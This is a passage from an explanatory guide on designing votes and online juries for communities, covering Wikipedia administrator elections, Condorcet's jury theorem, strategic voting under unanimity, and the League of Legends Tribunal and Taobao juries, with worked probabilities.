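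Wikipedia's editors did, however, agree to try elections for administrators. Requests for adminship had fallen from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016 and then averaged about 23 a year, which suggested that the process was putting people off. In an election, several candidates answer questions for five days, and editors then vote by secret ballot for seven days. Candidates need 70% support and at least 20 votes in support, according to Wikipedia's administrator elections page. The number of places isn't fixed, so all of the candidates can win, or none.

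| Election | Candidates | Withdrew | Elected | Not elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 35 | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 17 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report in *Offline* that every winner in the May 2026 election had between 80% and 90% support and two candidates lost. Fewer people now run and a larger share of them win, perhaps because weaker candidates have seen the earlier results and decided not to run. The trend therefore doesn't show that voters have become more generous.

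The two processes would treat some candidates differently. Five of the 16 candidates in July 2025 had between 65% and 75% support. Of these, only the two above 70% became administrators. After a request for adminship, bureaucrats could have accepted or rejected any of the five. A fixed threshold is quicker and easier to check, but a candidate with 69% support loses even if half the objections rest on a misunderstanding. The comparison is approximate because people may oppose a candidate more readily when they don't have to sign their names.

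The minimum of 20 supporters made no difference in July 2025, since even the least popular candidate had 56. It is still a better safeguard than a participation quorum, partly because the voting software hides people's choices but publishes who voted. With a quorum, opponents could win by boycotting the election, so anyone on the list of voters would look like a supporter.

Wikipedia and its sister sites were already requiring a minimum number of yes votes in some elections by 2006. The Signpost's *Steward election* (2006) reports that candidates for steward, a role with powers across all the sites, needed 80% support and at least 30 votes in favour. Nine of the 16 candidates met both requirements.

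An administrator who has to seek re-election after a recall petition needs only 55%, so 60% is enough to keep the role but not to gain it. This favours sitting administrators, just as high thresholds favour existing rules, but it also protects those who have made enemies by enforcing unpopular rules. After the July 2025 election, editors discussed the ordinary threshold and kept it at 70%. A discussion in 2026 also left most of the rules unchanged. Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) report in *Again and Again* that the issues settled by August brought one change, which lets election monitors remove blatantly inappropriate questions to candidates.

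### When voting ends

The closing date, like the threshold, can decide the result of a vote. Suppose the 200 members need 60% of the votes cast to pass a proposal. After three days the count is 30 to 12, or 71% in favour, so the proposal would pass if voting closed then. By the seventh day, members who only log in at weekends have also voted, and the proposal fails with a count of 38 to 30, or 56%. Someone who can see the running count and choose when voting ends can therefore sometimes choose the result.

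Debian's leader may lengthen or shorten the normal two-week voting period by up to a week. Nobody sees the votes until the end, which removes most of the opportunity for abuse, though a leader might still guess that a shorter vote would favour the more active developers.

A jury of three can safely stop after two matching votes, but a vote of all members needs far more before its result is certain. If the threshold is 60% of votes cast, a proposal put to the 200 members is certain to pass only once it has 120 yes votes. At 119 to 0, the other 81 members could still vote no and bring the share down to 59.5%. The proposal is certain to fail once 81 members have voted no. Few votes in a community of volunteers reach either count, so a rule that allows early closing only when the result is certain will rarely save time.

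Ending a vote early saves time but carries some risk. The open-source project with the automated rule drops its 120-hour wait once a change has 100 votes and nobody has voted against it. People who look on the fourth day may find the change already in the code, but anyone who sees it earlier can restore the full wait with one no vote. On Wikipedia, bureaucrats can end a request for adminship early if it is unlikely to succeed, and other editors can close a hopeless one. Only a bureaucrat can declare a request successful, and they normally have to wait the full seven days. This difference is sensible because a rejected candidate can try again later, while an administrator appointed too soon already has the power to block people.

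If voters may change their votes, no result is certain until voting closes. Under Debian (2016), an earlier version of the constitution, a Technical Committee vote ended once the outcome was "no longer in doubt", but members could also change their votes. Read literally, these rules conflict, since five votes in favour on a committee of eight could still become five against. The current version adds "assuming no members change their votes". A member who wants to change their vote can therefore lose the chance, but the others don't have to wait a week for a result that is very unlikely to change.

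Letting people change their votes is useful when new facts come up during a long vote. RuneScape Wiki, a wiki about an online game, allowed this throughout its 12-day election in March 2026. It is riskier when there is a participation quorum, especially if members can see the count and withdraw their votes. In the vote of 39 to 1, the lone opponent could realize an hour before closing that voting no was a mistake, and defeat the proposal by withdrawing the vote and bringing turnout below the quorum.

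## Choosing a jury's size and the votes it needs

A jury needs no quorum, because the community can replace a juror who doesn't answer. But its decision depends partly on chance, since a different jury drawn from the same 200 members might have decided the other way. The effect of chance depends on the jury's size (*n*) and threshold (*k*), and the best values differ between matters of taste, such as a channel's name, and questions of fact.

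### How well a few jurors stand in for everyone

Suppose a share *s* = 60% of members would approve the new channel name, and the *n* jurors vote without discussing it. The chance that exactly *j* jurors vote yes is C(*n*, *j*) × *s*ʲ(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. If approval needs at least *k* yes votes, the chance of approval is the sum of these terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*.

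In a two-of-three jury, exactly two jurors vote yes with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three do with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The sum is 0.648, the 65% mentioned earlier. The table gives the chance of approval for larger juries and higher thresholds.

| Jurors | Bare majority | At least two-thirds | All jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 (2 votes) | 0.65 (2 votes) | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.71 (4 votes) | 0.42 (5 votes) | 0.03 |
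| 13 | 0.77 (7 votes) | 0.35 (9 votes) | 0.001 |

A larger jury behaves more like a full vote with the same threshold. In a full vote, a proposal with 60% support passes under a simple majority and fails under a two-thirds rule, so as the jury grows, approval becomes more likely under the first and less likely under the second. With three jurors, both thresholds require two votes, so a community that wants a two-thirds rule to be stricter than a simple majority needs a larger jury.

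Even a jury of 13 goes against the majority of members almost a quarter of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 65 jurors, which defeats the purpose of having a jury. Small juries do much better when opinion is lopsided. If 80% of members like the new name, a jury of three approves it 90% of the time and a jury of seven 97%.

These figures assume a very large community. In a small one, each supporter who joins the jury leaves fewer supporters for the remaining seats, so lopsided juries are rarer. If *M* of *N* members are in favour, the exact chance of *j* yes votes on a jury of *n* is C(*M*, *j*) × C(*N* − *M*, *n* − *j*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*). In a community of 20 with 12 in favour, majority juries of 3, 7 and 13 approve with probability 0.66, 0.75 and 0.89. For 13 jurors from 200 members, the correction changes the approval probability by less than one percentage point. As a rule of thumb,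 the correction multiplies the typical spread in the number of yes votes by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), cutting it by 3% for 13 jurors out of 200 and by 39% for 13 out of 20.

Size also affects whose views the jury hears. If a tenth of the members are newcomers, the chance that a jury includes at least one is 27% with 3 jurors, 52% with 7 and 75% with 13. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of studies of court juries, which found that larger juries were more likely to include a non-white member. They also deliberated longer and more thoroughly, without leaning towards either verdict.

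Discussion changes these probabilities, most of all when the threshold is high. Seven jurors who must all agree approve the name with probability 0.03 if they vote only once, but that figure doesn't apply if they keep talking until they agree. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) describes a study in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 American trials to reconstruct their first ballots. The side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. If online juries behave the same way, a unanimous jury of seven that talks first will approve the name about as often as a majority jury, though it will take longer and sometimes reach no decision.

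### Condorcet's jury theorem

When a question has a right answer, a jury can be more reliable than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct, each juror picks it with the same probability *p*, *p* is above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent, so one juror's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Then, as a jury with an odd number of members grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards 100%.

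If each juror is right with probability *p*, all three jurors on a panel are right with probability *p*³, and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is the sum, 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The difference between this and a single juror's accuracy, *p*, is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This is positive whenever *p* is between one half and one, so a majority of three is then right more often than a single juror. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

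At any jury size, two extra jurors can change the result only if the existing jury splits by a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right and overturn a right one if both are wrong. If *p* is above one half, the first happens more often than the second. Going from 2*m* + 1 jurors to 2*m* + 3 raises accuracy by C(2*m* + 1, *m*) × (*p*(1 − *p*))ᵐ⁺¹ × (2*p* − 1).

The table shows how often the majority is right under different assumptions about the jurors.

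| Each juror is right | 1 juror | 3 | 7 | 13 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 70% of the time | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 70% on average, with shared errors | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The 60% row matches the earlier figures for a community with 60% support because the formula is the same. But on a question of taste, 77% is the jury's chance of matching the majority, not its chance of being right. The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, which excludes choosing a channel's name. A jury ruling on a borderline post is mostly sampling members' opinions of what the rule should forbid.

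Jurors must also be *right more often than not*. When they aren't, the same theorem implies that larger juries are more likely to be wrong, as the first row shows. Few groups are that bad across all cases, but many are on one type of case. For example, jurors might recognise 90% of real insults but also mistake 60% of friendly sarcasm for insults. Their average accuracy looks respectable, but enlarging the jury makes it worse at judging sarcasm.

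*Independence* fails most often. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, their votes will still be correlated if they share evidence, concepts or distractions. The last row of the table comes from an example of this. In five cases out of six, the evidence is clear and each juror is right 80% of the time. In the sixth, the jurors see a screenshot that cuts off the earlier messages, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each juror is still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority can't be right more than 83% of the time, however large the jury, because adding jurors who see the same screenshot doesn't correct the mistake.

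It is hard to rescue the theorem by treating the two kinds of case separately. When the screenshot is misleading, the jurors' errors may well be independent, but the jurors are no longer right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) replace Condorcet's premise with a weaker one, described in the Stanford entry. They assume that, across cases, jurors' competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. They conclude that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

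The example above meets their condition, but a small change would violate it. If one case in five is misleading and jurors are right 30% of the time in those cases, they are still right 70% of the time on average, but the jury's accuracy peaks at 13 jurors and then falls slightly as more are added.

Discussion is another source of correlation. If everyone follows the first person to speak, seven jurors are only as accurate as one. Hedden, in *Should Juries Deliberate?*, argues on these grounds, and from evidence about group judgement, that juries shouldn't hold free discussions. He doubts that discussion helps jurors pool evidence much, citing a study in which it improved mock jurors' memories only slightly but made them more confident whether or not they were right.

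In an online experiment for *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) changed participants' pseudonyms so that the same jury could judge a similar case without knowing it had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority. Combining members' views without discussion made the results less consistent. Consistency matters to members who want like cases treated alike, but a jury can be consistently wrong, for example by mistaking sarcasm for abuse every time.

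### Setting the threshold when one error is worse

A jury reviewing a reported post can err by removing an acceptable post or by keeping one that breaks the rule. Requiring more votes to remove a post makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is.

Suppose a community thinks removing an acceptable post is twice as bad as keeping one that breaks the rule, and half of the reported posts break the rule. Seven jurors vote independently on each post. The posts are difficult, and each juror is right 60% of the time, whether or not the post breaks the rule. The table shows what happens to 100 acceptable posts and 100 rule-breaking ones.

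| Votes needed to remove | Acceptable posts removed | Rule-breaking posts kept | Cost, counting removals twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 10 | 126 |
| 4 | 29 | 29 | 87 |
| 5 | 10 | 58 | 78 |
| 6 | 2 | 84 | 88 |
| 7 | 0 | 97 | 97 |

Five votes is the best threshold, and it can be found without the table. If *P* is the probability that the post breaks the rule, removing it has an expected loss of 2(1 − *P*) and keeping it has an expected loss of *P*. Removal is therefore better when *P* is above two-thirds, meaning odds of more than 2 to 1. The odds start at 1 to 1. Each vote to remove multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote to keep divides them by 1.5. A 4–3 vote leaves them at 1.5, which is too low, while a 5–2 vote raises them to about 3.4.

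The number of votes needed depends on how often jurors are right and how many reported posts break the rule. If jurors are right 70% of the time and half of reported posts break the rule, a 4–3 vote to remove a post gives odds of 2.3 to 1 that it breaks the rule. A bare majority is then enough, even though a wrongful removal is twice as bad as leaving up a post that breaks the rule. If jurors are right only 60% of the time and a third of reported posts break the rule, the community should require six of the seven votes. A community should therefore require more votes if its members report posts carelessly.

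The calculation depends on the margin between the two sides, not on the percentage. In the original example, removal needs a margin of three votes, which means three of three jurors (100%), five of seven (71%) or eight of thirteen (62%). The larger juries make fewer mistakes overall. Requiring eight of thirteen votes removes about as many acceptable posts as requiring five of seven, but leaves up 43 rule-breaking posts instead of 58.

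Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, use a more detailed model and reach a similar conclusion for courts. They recommend either small unanimous juries or large ones that needn't be unanimous. Their model counts a hung jury, which can't reach a verdict, as a third bad outcome. A community can leave this out if the post stays up when the jury misses its threshold, but should include it if a failed jury means drawing a new one.

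A formula by Christian List considers only the margin of a vote, so a vote of 55 to 45 is as strong as a vote of 10 to 0. Grim and colleagues discuss the formula and quote two philosophers, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who find this very counterintuitive. The formula is correct if its assumptions hold, but the vote itself can be a reason to doubt them. If jurors were independent and right 80% of the time, 100 of them would almost never split 55 to 45. A split that close suggests that the question is harder than expected, or that many jurors are answering a different one.

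Unanimous agreement can also be suspicious. *When Consensus Acquits* models a court whose judges might all be under the same improper influence. Judges may vote unanimously to convict because they are honest and the evidence is overwhelming, or because they are following orders, so the best rule in the model acquits when the vote to convict is unanimous and convicts when there is some dissent. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had such a rule. An online community would struggle to explain why a post stayed up because all seven jurors voted to remove it, and anyone who knew the rule could exploit it by adding or withholding one vote. It would be better to check how the jurors were drawn when a divisive case ends 7–0.

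### Why unanimity may not protect the innocent

In the table for seven jurors, requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful removals, but this assumes that each juror votes according to their private belief. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that jurors who care about the outcome may have a reason to vote against that belief.

Suppose a jury of seven removes a post only if everyone votes to remove it, and one juror, Ana, thinks the post is acceptable. Her vote affects the result only if the other six all vote to remove the post, because a single vote to keep it is enough. But if six people have independently concluded that the post breaks the rule, Ana is probably mistaken, so she should vote to remove it if she wants the right result.

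The other six can reason in the same way, and then we can no longer tell what they believe from their votes. In the model's equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, jurors who think the post breaks the rule vote to remove it, and those who think it is acceptable sometimes do too. The next table shows the results for jurors who are right 70% of the time, when half of reported posts break the rule and a wrongful removal is again twice as bad as wrongly keeping a post.

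| Rule and behaviour | Acceptable posts removed | Rule-breaking posts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7, honest votes | 2.9% | 35% |
| 5 of 7, strategic votes | 3.5% | 34% |
| 7 of 7, honest votes | 0.02% | 92% |
| 7 of 7, strategic votes | 5.5% | 67% |

With strategic jurors, unanimity is worse than five of seven on both counts. A juror who thinks the post is acceptable votes to remove it 52% of the time under unanimity but 2% under five of seven, because a juror whose vote decides a five-of-seven case knows that two others also have doubts. Under unanimity, adding jurors increases the share of acceptable posts removed, from 3.6% with three jurors to 5.5% with seven and 6.1% with 13.

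*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Each group had to guess which of two jars it had been assigned, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Each subject privately saw one ball, whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time. The experiment varied group size (three or six), the votes needed to "convict" (a majority or all) and whether the group held a straw poll first.

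Under unanimity without a straw poll, subjects who drew an "innocent" ball still voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%. Many people therefore voted against their own evidence, and more did so in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted, which affected the verdicts. The theory predicted that wrongful convictions under unanimity would rise from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six, but Guerra and colleagues note that the larger groups convicted fewer innocents.

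In the main theoretical reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (1997) added to the model either mistrials or communication among jurors before the vote. He found general conditions under which honest voting is again an equilibrium, and under those conditions requiring unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

Talking before the vote helps because Ana no longer has to guess what the others believe. Suppose the seven jurors hold an honest straw poll, and it comes out four to three for removal. If each juror is right 70% of the time, that majority is enough to justify removing the post, so all seven can vote to remove it. If the poll goes the other way, they can all vote to keep it, so the number of votes the rules require hardly matters. But this works only if jurors have similar standards. A juror who would remove a post on slight suspicion has a reason to exaggerate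 in the straw poll, which gives the others a reason not to trust it.

Mistrials help in another way. Povilonis (2026) notes that 49 American states require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict in serious criminal cases, and otherwise the jury hangs. A juror's vote can then also matter when all the others want to acquit, so having the deciding vote no longer points only to guilt. In most online juries, the post stays if the jurors can't agree, just as the defendant goes free in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. Their warning may therefore apply better to online juries than to criminal courts.

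Researchers also disagree about whether unanimity improves the discussion itself. Grim and colleagues cite a mock-jury study by Reid Hastie and others, in which juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer, covered more facts, corrected more mistakes and heard more from the minority than juries with a two-thirds rule. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen, who was less convinced, as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". The mock-jury study is the more direct evidence, but it shows only that the discussion was longer and better, not that the verdicts were more accurate.

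A community that wants to protect authors can rely on unanimity if its jurors discuss each case and can see each other's reasons. If jurors only click a button, requiring five votes out of seven is safer, because unanimity gives a doubtful juror more reason to ignore their own judgement.

### When another juror isn't worth the time

Extra jurors improve accuracy by less and less, while each one takes about as much time as the last. To find the best size, a community has to measure both effects in the same unit. Suppose a wrong ruling takes up ten hours of members' time in arguments, appeals and repairs, and a juror spends ten minutes on a case. It makes sense to add jurors in pairs, because adding a fourth juror to a majority jury of three doesn't improve accuracy if a coin flip decides ties. Each pair spends 20 minutes on a case. The table shows how much time each pair saves by preventing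 errors, using the 70% jurors from before.

| Change in size | Gain, independent errors | Time saved | Gain, shared errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8.4 points | 50 minutes | 6.4 points | 38 minutes |
| 3 to 5 | 5.3 points | 32 minutes | 3.1 points | 18 minutes |
| 5 to 7 | 3.7 points | 22 minutes | 1.6 points | 10 minutes |
| 7 to 9 | 2.7 points | 16 minutes | 0.9 points | 6 minutes |

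The community should stop at seven jurors if their errors are independent, and at three if they share the misleading evidence described earlier. Each added pair helps less than the last, so once one pair isn't worth adding, no later pair is either. The best size also depends on how much time a mistake wastes. If it wastes only two hours, even the first extra pair isn't worth adding, and one person should decide. If it wastes 100 hours, the best size is 25 with independent errors and 11 with shared misleading evidence.

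Published estimates of the best jury size vary for the same reason. Grim and colleagues report that having more than 12 to 15 jurors added little value in one simulation, while the best number was one in another model that took costs into account. A community might still choose a jury larger than the calculated best size because members accept its rulings more readily.

How often jurors are right is the hardest number to find, and even courts don't know it. Kalven and Zeisel could only compare juries with judges, who agreed with the verdict in 78% of about 3,500 trials. In the rest, either the judge or the jury may have been wrong. A community can estimate it somewhat better by collecting 30 old cases whose answers are no longer in dispute and having ten members judge each one separately.

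The overall share of correct answers estimates *p*, and the pattern of mistakes shows whether members tend to get the same cases wrong. If members are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that seven or more of the ten get any given case wrong, so the test will probably include no such case. If one case in six is misleading, there should be four or five. The community can then check what those cases have in common. If they all came with cropped screenshots, showing jurors the whole conversation will help more than adding jurors.

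## Selecting and running a jury

Once a community has chosen the size and threshold of its juries, it has to run them. *Digital Juries* (Fan and Zhang, 2020) divides this work into five stages. The community selects the jurors, prepares them for the task, presents the case, combines their views into one verdict and enforces it. Suppose seven of the chat community's 200 members will judge the sarcastic post, and removing it takes five votes.

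### Who serves

The fairest starting point is to draw seven jurors at random from all 200 members, which gives each member a 3.5% chance of sitting on a particular jury. For a representative draw, the community first sorts members into groups and then draws a fixed number from each, such as four long-standing members and three newer ones.

A random draw doesn't guarantee a balanced jury. Abramson, writing about American courts, describes legal scholar Heather Gerken's distinction between "first-order" diversity, where each jury mirrors the community, and "second-order" diversity, where juries differ from one another and so give different groups power in different cases. Random selection produces the second kind, which is good enough for a community that hears a case every week. If a community will hold only one jury, such as one to decide whether to ban a founder, reserving a fixed share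 of seats for each group is safer, although members must first agree which groups matter.

Large platforms mostly rely on volunteers, who may differ greatly from other members. Suppose 20 of the 200 members want to remove all sarcasm. All 20 volunteer, as do 30 of the other 180. If the software draws seven jurors at random from these volunteers, opponents of sarcasm get the five seats they need to remove any post about once in 12 juries. If it draws from all members, this happens about once in 9,000 juries.

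A small community can invite randomly chosen members and let them refuse. If each member has a 50% chance of accepting, a list of 20 names will fill a jury of seven 94% of the time. The people who accept may still be unusual, but nobody is invited because they want to judge the case. The community should draw the whole list at once and work down it in order, because a moderator who can redraw in private can keep doing so until they get the jurors they want.

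The jury should exclude the post's author, whoever reported it and the moderator who first ruled on it. Each side might also be allowed to reject one juror without giving a reason. Without a limit, one side could reject everyone, as happened on LambdaMOO when Tchinek disqualified every arbitrator.

Platforms also set *qualifications* for jurors. League of Legends, an online team game, let players judge others only once they had reached level 30. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, requires jurors to have been members for a year, have a good credit history, complete training and pass an exam. These requirements keep out people who open an account just to vote, and a test can show that jurors understand the rule. But they also exclude newcomers, who may be the most likely to break a rule by accident. For the chat community, a month's membership and two practice cases would probably be enough.

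### What jurors see

Jurors on the League of Legends "Tribunal" saw chat logs and game statistics, according to MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal*. They also saw the in-game names of the accused player and the complainants, but not who the other jurors were, as Kotaku Australia reported. Taobao hides the names of both buyer and seller, and gives its own staff any case that jurors couldn't judge without sensitive personal information.

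Hiding names works less well among 200 people who talk every day, because regulars may recognise each other's jokes. It is still worth doing, but jurors should also be able to withdraw if they realise the case involves a close friend.

Whoever puts the evidence together can influence the verdict, for example by cropping a screenshot so that it hides the friendly exchange before a sarcastic post. A better file contains the post, the messages around it, the exact wording of the rule and a short statement from each side, and both sides can add messages to it. The jury doesn't need to see the author's past offences until it has decided whether the post broke the rule, because they matter for the penalty but are weak evidence of what the post meant.

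### Voting blind or talking first

Fan and Zhang tested two ways of reaching a verdict with 82 people in juries of six. In the first, each juror separately scored how toxic a post was and recommended what to do about it, in a single round of blind voting. In the second, jurors talked in a chat room for at least four minutes before voting, and could then keep talking and change their votes. For comparison, participants also saw the platform announce its own decision and give a reason.

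The participants rated the juries above the platform's own process for legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not for efficacy, and 55% of them liked the platform's process least. They rated juries that talked higher than blind voting for care. Those who preferred the platform's process mentioned its speed and the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's decision should be binding. These ratings come from people who had just served as jurors, and they may think well of a process that gave them a say. An author whose post the jury removed might rate it differently.

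Ratings also don't show whether discussion leads to better verdicts. Hu and colleagues tested whether it leads to consistent ones, and changed jurors' pseudonyms between cases so that they wouldn't recognise each other. Someone who had argued with "Robin" and "Heron" could meet the same two people again as "Maple" and "Finch" without realising it. Jurors who recognised each other might have remembered their first verdict and repeated it to look consistent.

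The juries reached the same decision on the parallel case about 63% of the time and were as consistent as individuals, according to a summary by the legal news site JD Supra, which reports 1,403 participants and 259 online trials. Earlier research had suggested that the first few comments would lead the same jury to different decisions on different days. When the researchers combined the answers of people who had not talked to each other, these artificial juries were consistent only about 46% of the time. For a yes-or-no verdict, even 63% would leave a lot to chance, since two coin tosses match half the time.

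Part of the consistency came from *group polarisation*, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction it already leans. Suppose four of six jurors lean towards removing a post. If two of them change their minds before a similar case, the majority switches sides. But if the first discussion won over the two doubters, at least four jurors must change their minds to reverse the majority. Discussion can therefore make verdicts steadier even if nobody has offered a good argument.

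A community can get some of the benefits of both designs by having jurors vote privately, write down their reasons, discuss them and then vote privately again. It should keep both sets of votes. If, after 20 cases, discussion has only enlarged the first majority, it hasn't changed any verdicts, and the community can decide whether the clearer reasons are worth the extra time.

Finding a time when all jurors can talk is hard. If each of six jurors is online 30% of the time, independently of the others, all six are online together only 0.07% of the time. A private thread that stays open for two days avoids this problem. In *Virtually the same?* (2026), 317 people watched a recording of a trial about a car accident and then deliberated in 54 mock juries, 24 in person and 30 virtually. The two kinds of jury didn't differ significantly on most measures. This is encouraging for online juries, though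 a slow written thread is less like an in-person meeting than a live conversation is.

### Rewards and the end of the Tribunal

Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, introduced the Tribunal in 2011. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) reports that the company was receiving thousands of complaints about players almost every day. Jurors received random cases and chose to punish, pardon or skip. They couldn't talk to each other, and Riot didn't tell them how many votes a punishment required. Once a case had enough votes to punish, the software banned the player temporarily. Riot's support staff audited the results.

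By December 2011, jurors had cast about 16 million votes and punished 1.4% of all players. Half of those punished improved their behaviour, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *League of Legends Reveals Tribunal Statistics to Punish or Pardon Reported Players* (2011). Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have improved anyway, for instance because they had just been having a bad week.

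Jurors who voted with the majority earned Influence Points, the game's currency. This rewarded them for predicting how other jurors would vote, rather than for judging cases accurately. Suppose 80% of cases end in punishment. A juror who always votes to punish earns the reward 80% of the time without reading the cases, while a careful juror who disagrees with the majority in a quarter of cases earns it 75% of the time.

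Riot took the Tribunal down in early 2014, supposedly to upgrade it, and had not restored it a year later, Kotaku reported. Riot later said it had not brought the Tribunal back because assembling enough voters was slow and the rewards had created a bias. Dot Esports suspects that some players voted guilty regardless of the evidence. Riot's Ben Forbes said a return was unlikely, according to *League of Legends’ Tribunal “Probably Isn’t Coming Back” Anytime Soon*. The original Tribunal never reopened, but RiftFeed's *Remember Tribunal?* (2022) reported that Riot was testing a somewhat similar system in top-level North American games that November.

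Juries on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, have lasted longer. Yu (2025) interviewed 15 of their jurors, who vote blind on whether posts break the rules. Users' sense of civic duty drives the system, but judging has also become partly entertainment and partly "hope labor", work that people do for little or no pay in the hope of later rewards. Yu argues that the lack of deliberation limits the juries' democratic legitimacy.

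A small community probably shouldn't pay its jurors. With ten cases a month and seven jurors per case, each member would serve about four times a year, which is light enough that a thank-you is sufficient. If the community does offer a reward, it should give the same amount for every completed case, however the juror votes. Because this still encourages jurors to rush, the community might also check whether they opened the evidence.

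### Buyers and sellers as jurors on Taobao

Taobao rewards jurors this way, giving them ten experience points for each dispute they judge. It set up its Public Jury in 2012, partly to relieve its customer service staff. About 400 employees were handling complaints on a platform with billions of transactions a year, according to Alizila's *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*. In a typical dispute, the buyer wants a refund for goods that don't match their description, and the seller refuses. Volunteers read both sides' evidence and vote without seeing each other's votes. If the buyer wins, Taobao can take the money from the seller's deposit.

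Taobao's jury has no fixed size, because voting stops when one side reaches the required number of votes. That number was originally 16, so 16 to 31 people voted on each case. Taobao lowered it to seven in August 2017, which meant seven to 13 voters, and returned it to 16 in January 2018. The median case took 40 minutes under the seven-vote rule and 22 hours under the 16-vote rule, compared with three to four days when Taobao's own staff decided. The appendices by Kwan and colleagues show that jury size explains only part of the difference between the two rules. The median wait for the first vote was three minutes under the seven-vote rule and 13 hours under the 16-vote rule, and Taobao also changed how many cases it sent out.

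Sellers often complained that most jurors were buyers and sided with other buyers. Kwan, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms*, tested this with 6.2 million votes on 618,329 disputes between June 2016 and February 2018. They compared buyers and sellers who voted on the same case, so a difference couldn't result from one group getting easier cases. Seller jurors were about four percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to favour the seller, or roughly 10% more likely, since about 40% of all votes went to sellers. The gap was about a third larger among later voters in cases where the first three votes had split two to one.

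The gap was much smaller among experienced jurors. It was 23 percentage points among jurors who had never judged a case and 1.3 points at the experience level of the median vote. It also narrowed as the same jurors gained experience, so the decline wasn't only due to biased jurors leaving.

However, the median vote came from someone who had judged more than 10,000 cases. The top 1% of jurors cast over 70% of the votes, while the median juror judged three cases in the whole period. The fitted curve implies a gap of about 15 points after 10 cases, 11 after 100 and 6 after 1,000. In a chat community where each member serves four times a year, a member would need 25 years to judge 100 cases. Such a community can't count on practice to remove bias, so it should keep people with a direct interest in a case off the jury.

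Telling jurors how past cases ended can bias their later votes. Taobao's jurors could see the results of cases they had judged, and those who thought their own side had lost too often became more likely to vote for it.

Bias among jurors changed few rulings, because most disputes weren't close and experienced jurors cast most of the votes. In simulations of the seven-vote rule, bias changed about 0.3% of outcomes if only sellers were biased and 2.2% if only buyers were. If both were biased, the true figure probably lies between these, since their biases would partly cancel out. Kwan and colleagues then simulated several changes to the system, and the table shows how each would alter the number of rulings affected by bias.

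| Change to the seven-vote rule | If only sellers are biased | If only buyers are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Require 16 votes | 5% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Send close cases to experienced jurors | 71% fewer | 41% fewer |
| Also reserve clear cases for beginners | 63% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Let beginners vote first | 10% more | 54% more |
| Recruit twice as many new jurors | 15% more | 17% more |

A 16-vote requirement more than doubles the work but does little to reduce bias, because experienced jurors respond first and the extra votes come from beginners. It works much better to send a case to experienced jurors when the first five votes split three to two. Reserving clear cases for beginners gives them practice where a mistake is unlikely to matter.

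By the end of 2018 Taobao's jurors had decided 16 million cases of all kinds. Liu writes in an excerpt published by the magazine Sixth Tone that buyers and sellers who can't settle a dispute themselves can take it to the jury or to a Taobao employee. Several Chinese companies have copied the idea, including the food delivery service Meituan and the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

### Giving reasons and carrying out the verdict

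Someone whose post was removed can learn from a vote count that five people were against it, but not what to do differently next time. If jurors talk, one of them can write a short explanation for the others to approve. After a blind vote, the community has to piece together the reasons from separate answers and can make mistakes in doing so.

Suppose a post breaks the rule only if it is insulting and also refers to a particular member. Three jurors decide by majority:

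| Juror | Insulting? | About a member? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

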